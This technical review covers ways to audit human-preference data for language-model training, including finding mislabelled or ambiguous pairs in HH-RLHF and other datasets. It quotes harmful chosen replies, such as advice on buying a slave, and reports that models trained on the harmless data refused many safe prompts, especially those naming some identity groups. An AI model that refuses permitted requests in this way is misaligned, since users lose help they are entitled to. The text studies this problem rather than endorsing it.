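average shift: e(i) = mean of Δ(i, j) over the 15 neighbours

score: z(i) = (e(i) − mean of e) / (standard deviation of e)

The mean and standard deviation in the last line cover the pair and its 15 neighbours. This removes shifts that any example would cause, for instance by showing the model how to format its answer.

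One example in the paper comes from the HH-RLHF test set. A user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive, and adds, "I think I am finez." The chosen reply suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one advises against driving and offers to call an Uber. In a neighbouring pair, a user asks for help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the chosen reply refuses.

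Suppose the language model gives the first label a probability of 0.60 on its own and 0.15 after seeing the neighbour, a shift of ln(0.15/0.60), or −1.39. If the only two other neighbours change the probability from 0.60 to 0.30 and 0.55, the average shift is −0.72. If the averages in this neighbourhood have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the score is (−0.72 − 0.10)/0.35, or −2.3. The researchers flag scores about two standard deviations or more from the median, so this pair would probably go to the arbitrator.

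The real arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the drink-driving label as wrong, which seems right. The worker may have forgotten that workers on the harmless part were supposed to pick the *more* harmful reply.

The method's name refers to the Shapley value, which divides credit for a result by averaging each contributor's effect over every possible group. Trying every group of 15 neighbours would take 32,768 runs per pair, so the method tries the neighbours one at a time. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of neighbours with rankings from a sample of larger groups for 200 responses in HelpSteer2. The correlation averaged 0.66, close to the 0.73 between rankings from two halves of that sample, so the shortcut loses little.

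### Results on HH-RLHF

The researchers flagged 8,500 training pairs, or 5.3% of the total. The arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the cases it judged. Sometimes the neighbour had the wrong label, so the flagged entry was at fault in only 32.4% of cases. For randomly chosen entries put through the same comparison, the figure was 14.9%. In a smaller audit with 350 entries per group, the rates were 32.1% and 36.6% at the two ends of the score and 19.7% for random entries.

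A flagged pair is roughly twice as likely to have a wrong label as a randomly chosen pair, but most of the errors are outside the shortlist. If 14.9% of all labels are wrong by the arbitrator's standard, HH-RLHF contains about 24,000 wrong labels, and the shortlist includes 2,750 of them, or around 11%.

The neighbours matter most at the low end of the score. There, the label's average log-probability fell from about −1.8 without an example to −3.27 with one, or from 17% to 4% as a probability. The starting value was close to the average for the whole dataset, so a filter that scores each pair alone can't easily distinguish these pairs from the rest. Of 968 contradictions at this end, a filter based on the label's likelihood missed 965, and one based on the difference between the two options missed 961.

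For pairs at the high end, the language model initially gave the label a probability of only about 2.5%, and adding examples raised it. A simple likelihood filter should find many of these pairs with less compute.

Judging responses one at a time can also flag too many pairs, which may be why Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. They flagged 48% of SHP, a collection of comparisons between Reddit comments, but only 4% of HelpSteer and 6% of UltraFeedback, where each response has its own rating.

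Ratings allow another way to look for contradictions. In HelpSteer2, the researchers flagged top-rated responses that made the model worse at predicting other top-rated responses, then looked for similar responses with low ratings. The arbitrator confirmed 18 of 70 such cases, compared with 4 of 70 from unflagged responses. In one confirmed case, a user wanted articles about road-reporting systems for a student project. The response listed publications that the researchers could not verify and got 4 out of 4, while a similar response with unverifiable statistics got 1.

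These results depend on the arbitrator's judgement. When the researchers gave it 99 HH-RLHF pairs a second time, it repeated its verdict on 90. Agreement between different models was lower. On flagged pairs from the test set, any two of three arbitrators from different companies agreed 60–68% of the time, compared with the 53–57% expected by chance given that they confirmed contradictions in 38%, 35% and 25% of the pairs. Agreement is harder when all the pairs are suspicious, but one model's verdict is still weak evidence that a label is wrong.

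The method looks for wrong labels, not ambiguity. The arbitrator is instructed not to confirm a contradiction when both responses are poor or the choice is a toss-up, so a confirmed entry should have a wrong label. The 4,969 flagged pairs that it cleared may include ambiguous ones, but nobody separated those from the pairs with sound labels. Adding a "toss-up" verdict would be an easy improvement, but many ambiguous pairs would still never reach the arbitrator. If annotators chose at random throughout a neighbourhood, some examples would raise the label's probability and others would lower it, so the shifts would largely cancel out.

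Unusual prompts are also a problem. If a pair has no close neighbours, a large shift may only mean that the example was about a different topic.

### Labels that training did not fit

The loss on the confirmed contradictions rose during DPO training. Near the end of the run, the model ranked the chosen response higher on 71% of a clean sample, 64% of the flagged entries that the arbitrator had cleared, and 41% of the confirmed contradictions. Accuracy on the contradictions stayed below 50% throughout the run.

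The model moved away from these labels early on. After 100 of 1,254 steps, the loss was nearly the same for every group. The researchers calculated each pair's gradient at that point and compared it with the change in the model's parameters over the next 500 steps. To a first approximation, that change would raise the loss on 56.7% of the confirmed contradictions and 37.0% of the clean pairs.

This doesn't prove the labels are wrong, because labels that reflect a minority preference would be just as hard for the model to fit. The model also made only one pass over the data, so it had little chance to memorize individual labels. With more passes, it might well have fitted many of the contradictory ones.

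The arbitrator seems to have contributed more to this result than the neighbour score. The contradictions it found among randomly chosen entries had a similar accuracy to the others, at 45%.

The researchers also ranked pairs by their DPO loss after 600 training steps. This ranking separated contradictions from other pairs better than neighbour scoring did, scoring 0.706 against 0.657 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Training for 600 steps took 8.4 to 12.4 GPU-hours (hours on one A100 graphics processor), while neighbour scoring took 9.7. Neighbour scoring can be done before training, but a developer who is going to train a model anyway can record the losses with little extra computation.

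### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this to find labels that teach a reward model a particular bias. The auditor first collects a validation set of trusted pairs without the bias. The influence of a training pair d is then

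influence(d) = −g_val × H⁻¹ × g_d

Here g_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation set of trusted pairs, g_d is the gradient of the loss on the training pair, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive influence means giving the training pair more weight would increase the validation loss.

In the example of the 400 equally harmless pairs, the reward model has only one weight, 0.41 on eloquence. Suppose the auditor trusts a pair in which the plain response is better than the eloquent one. Then g_val is 0.60 and H is 0.24. If a training pair's label favours the eloquent response, g_d is −0.40 and the influence is −0.60 × (−0.40)/0.24, or +1.0. If the label favours the plain response, g_d is 0.60 and the influence is −1.5.

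All 240 labels in favour of eloquence therefore get the same positive score, although none of them is wrong. The score measures only whether a label pushes the model away from the trusted pairs, so a positive score doesn't mean the annotator made a mistake.

For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs takes 11.1 hours, and calculating every influence then takes about a minute and a half. An auditor can therefore test for several biases without compressing the gradients again.

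For a controlled test, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second set, they flipped 4.2% to favour responses that flattered or agreed with the user. In the table, as before, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Flipped labels favouring length | Flipped labels favouring sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.80 | 0.71 |
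| Low predicted probability of the label | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The method in the second row is close to ensemble voting with a single model, since a low probability means a low margin. It did poorly because the model had trained on the biased labels for four passes and had probably learned some of the bias.

The score depends heavily on the choice of validation set. About 50 trusted pairs were enough, as long as they favoured short responses, the opposite of the bias. When they favoured long responses, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.20, far below chance, because the method then flagged labels that favoured short responses. Trusted pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, gave a score of 0.62.

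The researchers also tried the method on HH-RLHF's original labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random pairs without seeing the labels.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for length: flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Test for length: random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Test for sycophancy: flagged | 55 | 36 | 9 |
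| Test for sycophancy: random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The flagged pairs had many more wrong labels than the random ones but about the same number of ties. So on real data, the method helped find wrong labels but not near-ties. The random rows also give rare human estimates of how common ties are in the helpful data (18% and 8%). With samples of 100, either figure could easily be off by several points.

### Which method to use

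The methods need different resources and have different blind spots.

| | Ensemble voting | Neighbour contradiction | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Several reward models | Embeddings, a language model and an arbitrator | One reward model and about 50 trusted pairs |
| Cost | About ten training runs | 9.7 GPU-hours and 8,500 arbitrator calls for HH-RLHF | 11.1 hours per 100,000 pairs, plus one training run |
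| Catches | Labels that go against the general pattern | Labels that clash with similar pairs | Labels that teach a chosen bias |
| Misses | Biases shared by most annotators | Errors on unusual prompts or shared by the neighbours | Biases that the trusted pairs don't test |
| Finds ambiguity? | Partly, through margins near zero | No | No |

Ensemble voting takes the most compute. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* puts 100 DPO runs on HH-RLHF at 2,600 GPU-hours, so ten runs would take about 260 if training a reward model takes about as much compute as a DPO run. Ensemble voting is worth the compute when an auditor wants a score for every pair and needs to find near-ties as well as errors. Using six public reward models instead takes less compute, since they only have to score the data.

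Neighbour contradiction suits a large dataset that nobody has trained on yet, especially one with many similar requests. It is less useful for a small or very varied dataset. Influence functions are the best choice once a developer has noticed a specific fault in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and wants to know which labels caused it.

None of these studies could measure how many errors its method missed across a whole dataset, because no large preference dataset comes with known correct labels. Yeh and Li call for a benchmark with at least partly verified labels. Until one exists, an auditor can mix a few hundred random pairs into the shortlist and have people judge them all without telling them which pairs are random. The error rate among the random pairs gives a rough estimate of how many wrong labels the dataset contains, and therefore how many the shortlist missed.

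## Reading a sample and describing what the data reward

Margins, neighbour scores and influence scores all concern the choice between two responses, so they don't show whether the chosen response is good. If both responses to a dangerous request are harmful, the label can still be correct and agree with the labels on similar pairs, and the pair can still have a large margin. A person who reads the pair will immediately see that both responses are harmful.

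Reading a random sample is enough to estimate how common such a problem is. Newer methods also use language models to describe which response features correlate with being chosen across the whole dataset.

### What 4,200 "harmless" responses contain

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations from the harmless part of HH-RLHF to see what kinds of response the crowdworkers had preferred, and settled on three categories. They then sorted a random sample of 4,200 chosen responses, a tenth of the roughly 42,000 total, into these categories by hand.

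| Category | What the chosen response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer: talks nonsense, repeats the question or doesn't understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one acceptable conversation, the user calls old people a burden to society, and the assistant says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. In an unhelpful one, the user asks for a list of perverse words, and the assistant gives only a placeholder where a word should be. In a harmful one, the user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the assistant recommends websites for buying a slave.

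Sometimes the rejected reply was even worse. In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The chosen reply sounds doubtful but asks whether the user has other homeless friends to pick from. The rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing too. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". The preference label is defensible, but a model that learns to imitate the chosen reply will learn to help frame people.

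The percentages describe only the chosen responses, so they don't show how many pairs are ambiguous. An auditor looking for ambiguity has to read both responses in a pair and apply the sorting procedure.

Chehbouni and colleagues trace many of these problems to Anthropic's decision not to define harm. Some workers tried to provoke the assistant with questions about violent crimes, while one asked what it would write in alphabet soup. The data do not record how severe each case is, so all cases count equally in training. Workers judging harm were also told to ignore every other quality of a reply, which made a confused reply as good as a thoughtful refusal.

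A definition alone would not have prevented the harmful 43.7%, because a worker shown two harmful replies still has to pass over one of them. In BeaverTails, a later safety dataset, annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm before ranking the pair. About 45% of the preferred responses were still harmful, but the annotators had marked them as unsafe, so a developer can find them.

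### How many conversations to read

For a random sample of n conversations in which a share p falls into some category, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.118 and n = 4,200, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the true share of acceptable responses is probably between 10.8% and 12.8%. A sample of 100 would have given a margin of about six points and a range from 5% to 18%.

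| Conversations read | Margin for a share of 5% | For 11.8% | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 6.3 points | 9.8 points |
| 400 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 4,200 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many conversations. The size of the dataset hardly affects the margin unless the sample is a large part of it. A hundred conversations are enough to show that acceptable responses are a small minority, but not to tell whether a new version of the data has raised their share from 12% to 15%.

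Small samples also miss rare problems. A kind of response that makes up 1% of the data has a 98% chance of appearing at least once among 400 conversations, but one that makes up 0.1% has only a 33% chance. A taxonomy built on 400 conversations should therefore cover the common cases but may well lack a category for something rare and dangerous.

The formula also assumes that readers classify every conversation correctly. Chehbouni and colleagues had only one person read each of the 4,200, but they collected two sets of labels for a further 400 to measure disagreement. The two sets had similar totals: 184 and 183 unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, 54 and 60 acceptable. (The second set adds up to 413, so at least one figure must be a misprint.) Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, which, given these totals, means the labels matched on about 70% of conversations. In one conversation, the assistant said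 it would rather the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one reader found harmful and another found acceptable.

The gap between 54 and 60 acceptable responses is 1.5 points, more than the sampling error in the full audit. Reading 2,100 conversations twice would have taken the same effort as reading 4,200 once. The sampling error would have grown only to 1.4 points, and the researchers would have known which conversations they disagreed on.

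They also trained a small classifier on their labels to sort the rest of the harmless data. It correctly classified 81% of harmful responses and 79% of unhelpful ones, but only 52% of acceptable ones, so a developer who used it to find good refusals would miss about half of them.

### What models learned from the same data

To see what models learn from these responses, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained each model on one of three versions of HH-RLHF: only the helpful part, the full dataset, or a filtered version without the 4% of pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained the models to imitate the chosen responses, then used DPO.

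The researchers then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, some of which merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
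| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmless data made the models refuse far more unsafe prompts, as Anthropic intended, but also many safe ones. The test counts any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so some of these refusals are failures to answer. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset apologized and said it didn't understand the question, while the version trained on the helpful part tried to answer. One would expect such failures from a model trained on the full dataset, since 44.5% of the chosen responses in the harmless data are failures.

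In a separate test, the chance that at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic fell from 54% to 16%. But replies that express confusion aren't toxic either, so this result doesn't show that the model learned to recognize harm. The experiment also doesn't show that a reward model would have the same fault. The models were trained to imitate the chosen responses before they were trained on pairs, and imitation alone could have taught them to express confusion.

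Refusal rates also varied by group. The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe questions. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of the data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part, so the names of some groups seem to have become spoiler features that signal danger.

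Removing the pairs with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for nearly every group, which supports this explanation. Part of the drop may reflect a general decline in refusals, since the filtered GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts. An audit that checks only for wrong labels would miss the problem, because the damage comes from how often the group's name appears in those conversations, and refusing may have been the right choice in every one of them.

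### Finding features without a list

Revel and colleagues chose *SEAL*'s features by hand and left out length. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts its features from the data in three steps.

1. Convert each response into an embedding and subtract one from the other. Then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few learned features. It has 32 features in total and uses about four per pair.
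2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. Keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its actual values.
3. Estimate how each remaining feature affects the choice, with the difference in length held constant:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

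On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass the check in the second step. The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying annotators, to see which preferences the responses could reveal. If no pair contrasts religious with secular advice, for example, the labels can't show which one people prefer. In PRISM, which sampled responses from 21 models, the responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses under instructions to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

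Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features. The change in win rate is the number of percentage points a feature adds to or subtracts from a response's chance of being chosen.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
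| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

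The second row seems to contradict the manual audit, in which the chosen responses in the harmless part of HH-RLHF were often confused or evasive. This is probably because the regression pools the harmless and helpful parts. Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from the helpful part, where a deflecting answer usually loses. In the harmless part, a deflecting answer may win, or it may be common among both chosen and rejected responses. An auditor should run the regression on each part separately, because an average can hide opposite preferences.

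The sustainability result shows why someone still has to read the pairs. In the examples, users ask for stylish outfits for a formal event or help building a website, and one response talks about the environment instead. The annotators were probably rejecting an irrelevant answer, not environmentalism, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability even when the user asks about it.

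Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes raise a response's win rate on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, but lower it in HH-RLHF. Training on a mixture of such datasets, as developers often do, has the same drawbacks as pooling annotators who use different criteria.

If a dataset records who labelled each pair, the method can also distinguish preferences that annotators share from those that vary between them. In Community Alignment, the average effect of writing in paragraphs rather than lists is −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, so a label favouring paragraphs could reflect the annotator's real preference rather than a mistake.

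Several checks suggest that the features are meaningful. For example, some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four random features. But the features don't explain HH-RLHF very well. They score 0.587 at predicting its labels (0.5 is chance), while an ordinary reward model scores 0.789. They therefore capture only 30% of the reward model's gain over chance, compared with 93% on LMArena.

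Some of the missing information may concern how well a response fits its prompt, since the autoencoder takes only the responses as input. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the score of a predictor based on the full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four extra measurements: length, refusal, toxicity and prompt-response similarity. The best score on HH-RLHF rose from below 0.74 to 0.84, though similarity may account for only part of the gain. The autoencoder method is also poorly suited to finding factual errors, because embeddings are unlikely to contain information about whether an answer is correct.

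### Swapping 1,000 labels on LMArena

Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs behind the strong preference against refusals on LMArena. In many of them, the user chose a response that complied with a toxic request over one that refused. They swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabeled data.

Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The paper reports this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. So relatively few labels can have a large effect when they all push in the same direction, and an auditor can use a description of the data to find them.

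The new reward model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. It is also debatable whether the swapped labels were errors. LMArena's users presumably did prefer the answers they picked, so the sorting procedure would class many of these pairs as conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. Swapping the labels imposes a rule that harmlessness comes first. In one of the printed examples, a model refuses to write an interview with a plane crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. Many readers would call that dark humour and prefer the response that contains the interview. A developer who swaps labels in bulk should therefore read a sample of the affected pairs first, and should test whether the new model refuses safe requests, as the models trained on HH-RLHF did.

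### Principles that reproduce the labels

An older method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), produces written rules instead of numerical features. Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback that another model gives according to a list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* infers the principles from the labels.

1. Show a language model one labelled pair at a time and have it propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
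2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Have a language model apply each principle to every pair. It can favour either response or find the principle irrelevant.
5. Discard principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs or don't help to predict the labels. Rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keep the best few.

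To test the list of principles, the researchers gave it to a language model and counted how often the model's choices matched the original labels. A high match rate proves little if the model would have made the same choices without the list, so they reversed all the labels in a sample from AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements on answers to general instructions. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels on its own and 66% with a list derived from 65 other pairs, which shows that the principles carried information about the labels.

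Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on the harmless and helpful parts of HH-RLHF, with 100 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs from each. The lists from the harmless part always included a principle against promoting illegal actions, while those from the helpful part often concerned a helpful tone and engaging the user. Each list improved predictions on its own part but did not transfer well to the other, so even 100 pairs were enough to show that the two parts reward different things.

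The 10% threshold is a weakness for safety audits. Movva and colleagues found that engaging with violent or illegal requests distinguishes the responses in only 9% of HH-RLHF pairs, so a principle about it could fall just below the threshold in the combined data. Findeis and colleagues warn that subtle social and cultural biases are especially easy to miss, and that finding no harmful principles doesn't mean the data contain none. Very different lists of principles can also fit the labels equally well. A principle that predicts annotators' choices may not be the one they had in mind, and the same is true of the autoencoder's features.

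Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features from their own method and the ten strongest principles from the other on each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. However, when one regression included both methods' results on PKU-SafeRLHF, eight principles remained significant but only four features did. The principles tend to be broader and the features more specific, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

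A list of principles also leaves open what to do when two of them conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same lists in two ways. In the first, a language model read the whole list and chose a response; in the second, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures picked the same response only 73% of the time. The first matched the human labels in 64.5% of cases and the second in 60.7%. Discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones raised agreement between the procedures to 78%. *Democratic ICAI* instead has several personas debate each comparison, on the grounds that explanations from a single pass miss much of the nuance in complex decisions.

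Different language models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both labelled a principle as relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for two runs of the same model. Buyl and colleagues estimated conflict and indifference by using GPT-4o to apply 21 principles, so another model might well put many of the same pairs in a different category.

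Both methods can help an auditor choose what to read, but neither can establish whether a particular pair is ambiguous. An auditor will learn more about refusals from the 200 pairs with the strongest refusal feature than from 200 random ones. But the auditor can't use those 200 pairs to estimate how common a problem is, because they were picked for being extreme. Even if 80% of their labels are wrong, the share in the whole dataset could be 2%.

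## Choosing what to do with a flagged pair

Once an auditor has read a flagged pair and classified it, someone has to decide how to use it in training. Several of the options amount to changing two numbers in the reward model's loss:

loss = w × [−t × ln sigmoid(m) − (1 − t) × ln sigmoid(−m)]

Here m is the reward margin, w is the weight of the pair, and t is the probability that the chosen response is better. Ordinary training sets both w and t to 1. Flipping the label sets t to 0, dropping the pair sets w to 0, and smoothing the label puts t between 0.5 and 1. Developers can also collect better labels first or train a different kind of reward model.

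### Flipping and dropping

Flipping suits mislabelled pairs, but it helps only if most of the flipped labels were wrong. In the neighbour-based audit of HH-RLHF, the flagged entry was at fault in 32.4% of cases. At that rate, flipping 1,000 flagged entries without checking them would fix 324 labels and make 676 correct ones wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend flipping only if the developer can identify the noisy pairs accurately.

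Flipping ambiguous pairs can strengthen a spoiler feature. In the example of 400 equally harmless pairs, annotators chose the more eloquent response in 240, and the reward model scored the rejected response higher in the other 160. Flipping those 160 labels would make all 400 favour eloquence. The best-fitting weight on eloquence would then have no upper limit, whereas it was 0.41 with the original labels.

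When both responses are bad, the developer can drop the pair so that a policy doesn't learn to imitate the chosen response. But the label may still be correct, and a reward model can learn from it which of two harmful answers is worse. The developer could therefore remove the pair from the fine-tuning data and keep it for the reward model. Dropping many of these pairs would also leave few examples of dangerous requests, so a better option is to write a good response and pair it with each of the bad ones.

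Letting a reward model choose which pairs to drop is risky because it tends to keep the labels that fit its existing mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained two reward models together, each selecting low-loss pairs for the other. When the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels, this method reached 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 67.6% for a single model that selected its own pairs.

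### Smoothing near-ties

Label smoothing treats each label as having a probability α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) × ln sigmoid(m) − α × ln sigmoid(−m)

This is the split-vote loss with p = 1 − α, so the margin that minimizes the loss is ln((1 − α)/α). With α = 0.1, that is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Memorizing the pair to widen its margin past that value would now increase the loss.

A cap of 2.2 is still far too high for a near-tie, because it corresponds to 90% of people preferring one response. With α = 0.4 the cap is 0.41, and with α = 0.5 it is zero.

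Smoothing every label equally can also make a spoiler feature relatively more important. Suppose annotators choose the more eloquent response 60% of the time in one set of pairs and the more harmless response 95% of the time in another. Without smoothing, the best weights are 0.41 for eloquence and 2.94 for harmlessness. With α = 0.1, the weight on eloquence falls 20% to 0.32, while the weight on harmlessness falls 38% to 1.82. It therefore makes more sense to smooth only the near-ties.

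Experiments that smoothed whole datasets had mixed results. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 66.5% to 69.8%. When they trained with 40% of the labels flipped, smoothing lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 57.2%.

They also tested robust DPO, which corrects for a known share ε of randomly flipped labels. With L(m) = −ln sigmoid(m), its loss is

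loss = [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero and the correction is undefined, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about the correct ones. The correction therefore suits datasets with occasional labeling mistakes, but it doesn't help with pairs where annotators are equally likely to choose either response.

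### Using the strength of a preference

If annotators recorded how strongly they preferred a response, the developer can use that information in at least three ways:

margin loss = −ln sigmoid(m − δ), with a larger δ for stronger preferences

scaled loss = −s × ln sigmoid(m), with s = 1, 2 or 3

soft label = the smoothing loss, with a smaller α for stronger preferences

If the reward model scores the chosen response three points below the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 3.05. If the annotator also recorded the strongest preference, the margin loss with δ = 3 is 6.00 and the scaled loss with s = 3 is 9.15. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) argues that scaling should make training more robust, because annotation errors are more common among slight preferences. But scaling also triples the loss from a wrong label recorded as a strong preference.

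The margin loss and the scaled loss both keep falling as m grows, so neither limits the margin on a near-tie. They reduce the influence of slight preferences only relative to strong ones. Soft labels do limit the margin. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of strength, the best margins are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes all three methods because developers pick the numbers by hand without a model of how people assign the levels. It proposes estimating those numbers from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ranked categories.

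The public HH-RLHF pairs don't include the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues therefore used the average margin from their ten reward models as δ, and report that applying it to all the data improved accuracy. (Their printed formula puts δ outside the sigmoid, presumably a misprint, since δ would have no effect on training there.) The method widens margins that are already large in the ensemble, including any that are large because the models share a bias.

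### Recording a tie

For a near-tie, annotators can simply record that neither response is better. The reward model then needs a formula with three outcomes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted two such formulas from the 1960s and 1970s. In the older one, by Rao and Kupper,

P(A wins) = sigmoid(m − a)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−m − a)

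P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Here the margin m is A's score minus B's, and a is the smallest difference a judge can notice. With a = ln 3, two responses with equal scores tie half the time. At a margin of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25% of the time. Training on a tie moves the margin towards zero.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what happens when annotators must choose a winner anyway. If they break ties at random, A in this example receives 83% of the votes, and an ordinary reward model learns a margin of 1.61 instead of the true 2. The error is modest because the order of the responses doesn't change. It becomes more serious if annotators break ties by style, since the votes then favour the response with the preferred style.

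Chen and colleagues tested the effect of tied pairs in translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Ordinary DPO performed worse when the tied pairs were added with the slightly better output labeled as the winner. The DPO variants that labeled these pairs as ties performed about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and kept the policy closer to its starting model.

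Dropping near-ties, as the developers of Llama 3 did with similar responses, can leave a model that handles ties badly. On new tied pairs, the policy trained only on clear pairs had an average margin of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly preferred one response or the other almost arbitrarily. With the Rao–Kupper formula, the standard deviation was 1.3. The model also correctly identified 72% of tied pairs, up from 33%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a similar benefit for a reward model that judges generated video.

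These experiments used automatic scores to decide which pairs were tied, and Liu, Ge and Zhu used language models to label theirs. Human annotators may choose "tie" to save effort. A tie is also the wrong label when half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

### Collecting more labels or changing the instructions

Enough extra labels can distinguish a toss-up from a clear preference. Three independent annotators will all agree by chance on a quarter of pure toss-ups, and five will all agree on 6%. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when 90% of people agree. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) therefore recommends more comparisons for pairs whose win probability is close to 0.5. The developer should then use the share of votes as t, since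 a majority vote would discard most of the information from the extra labels.

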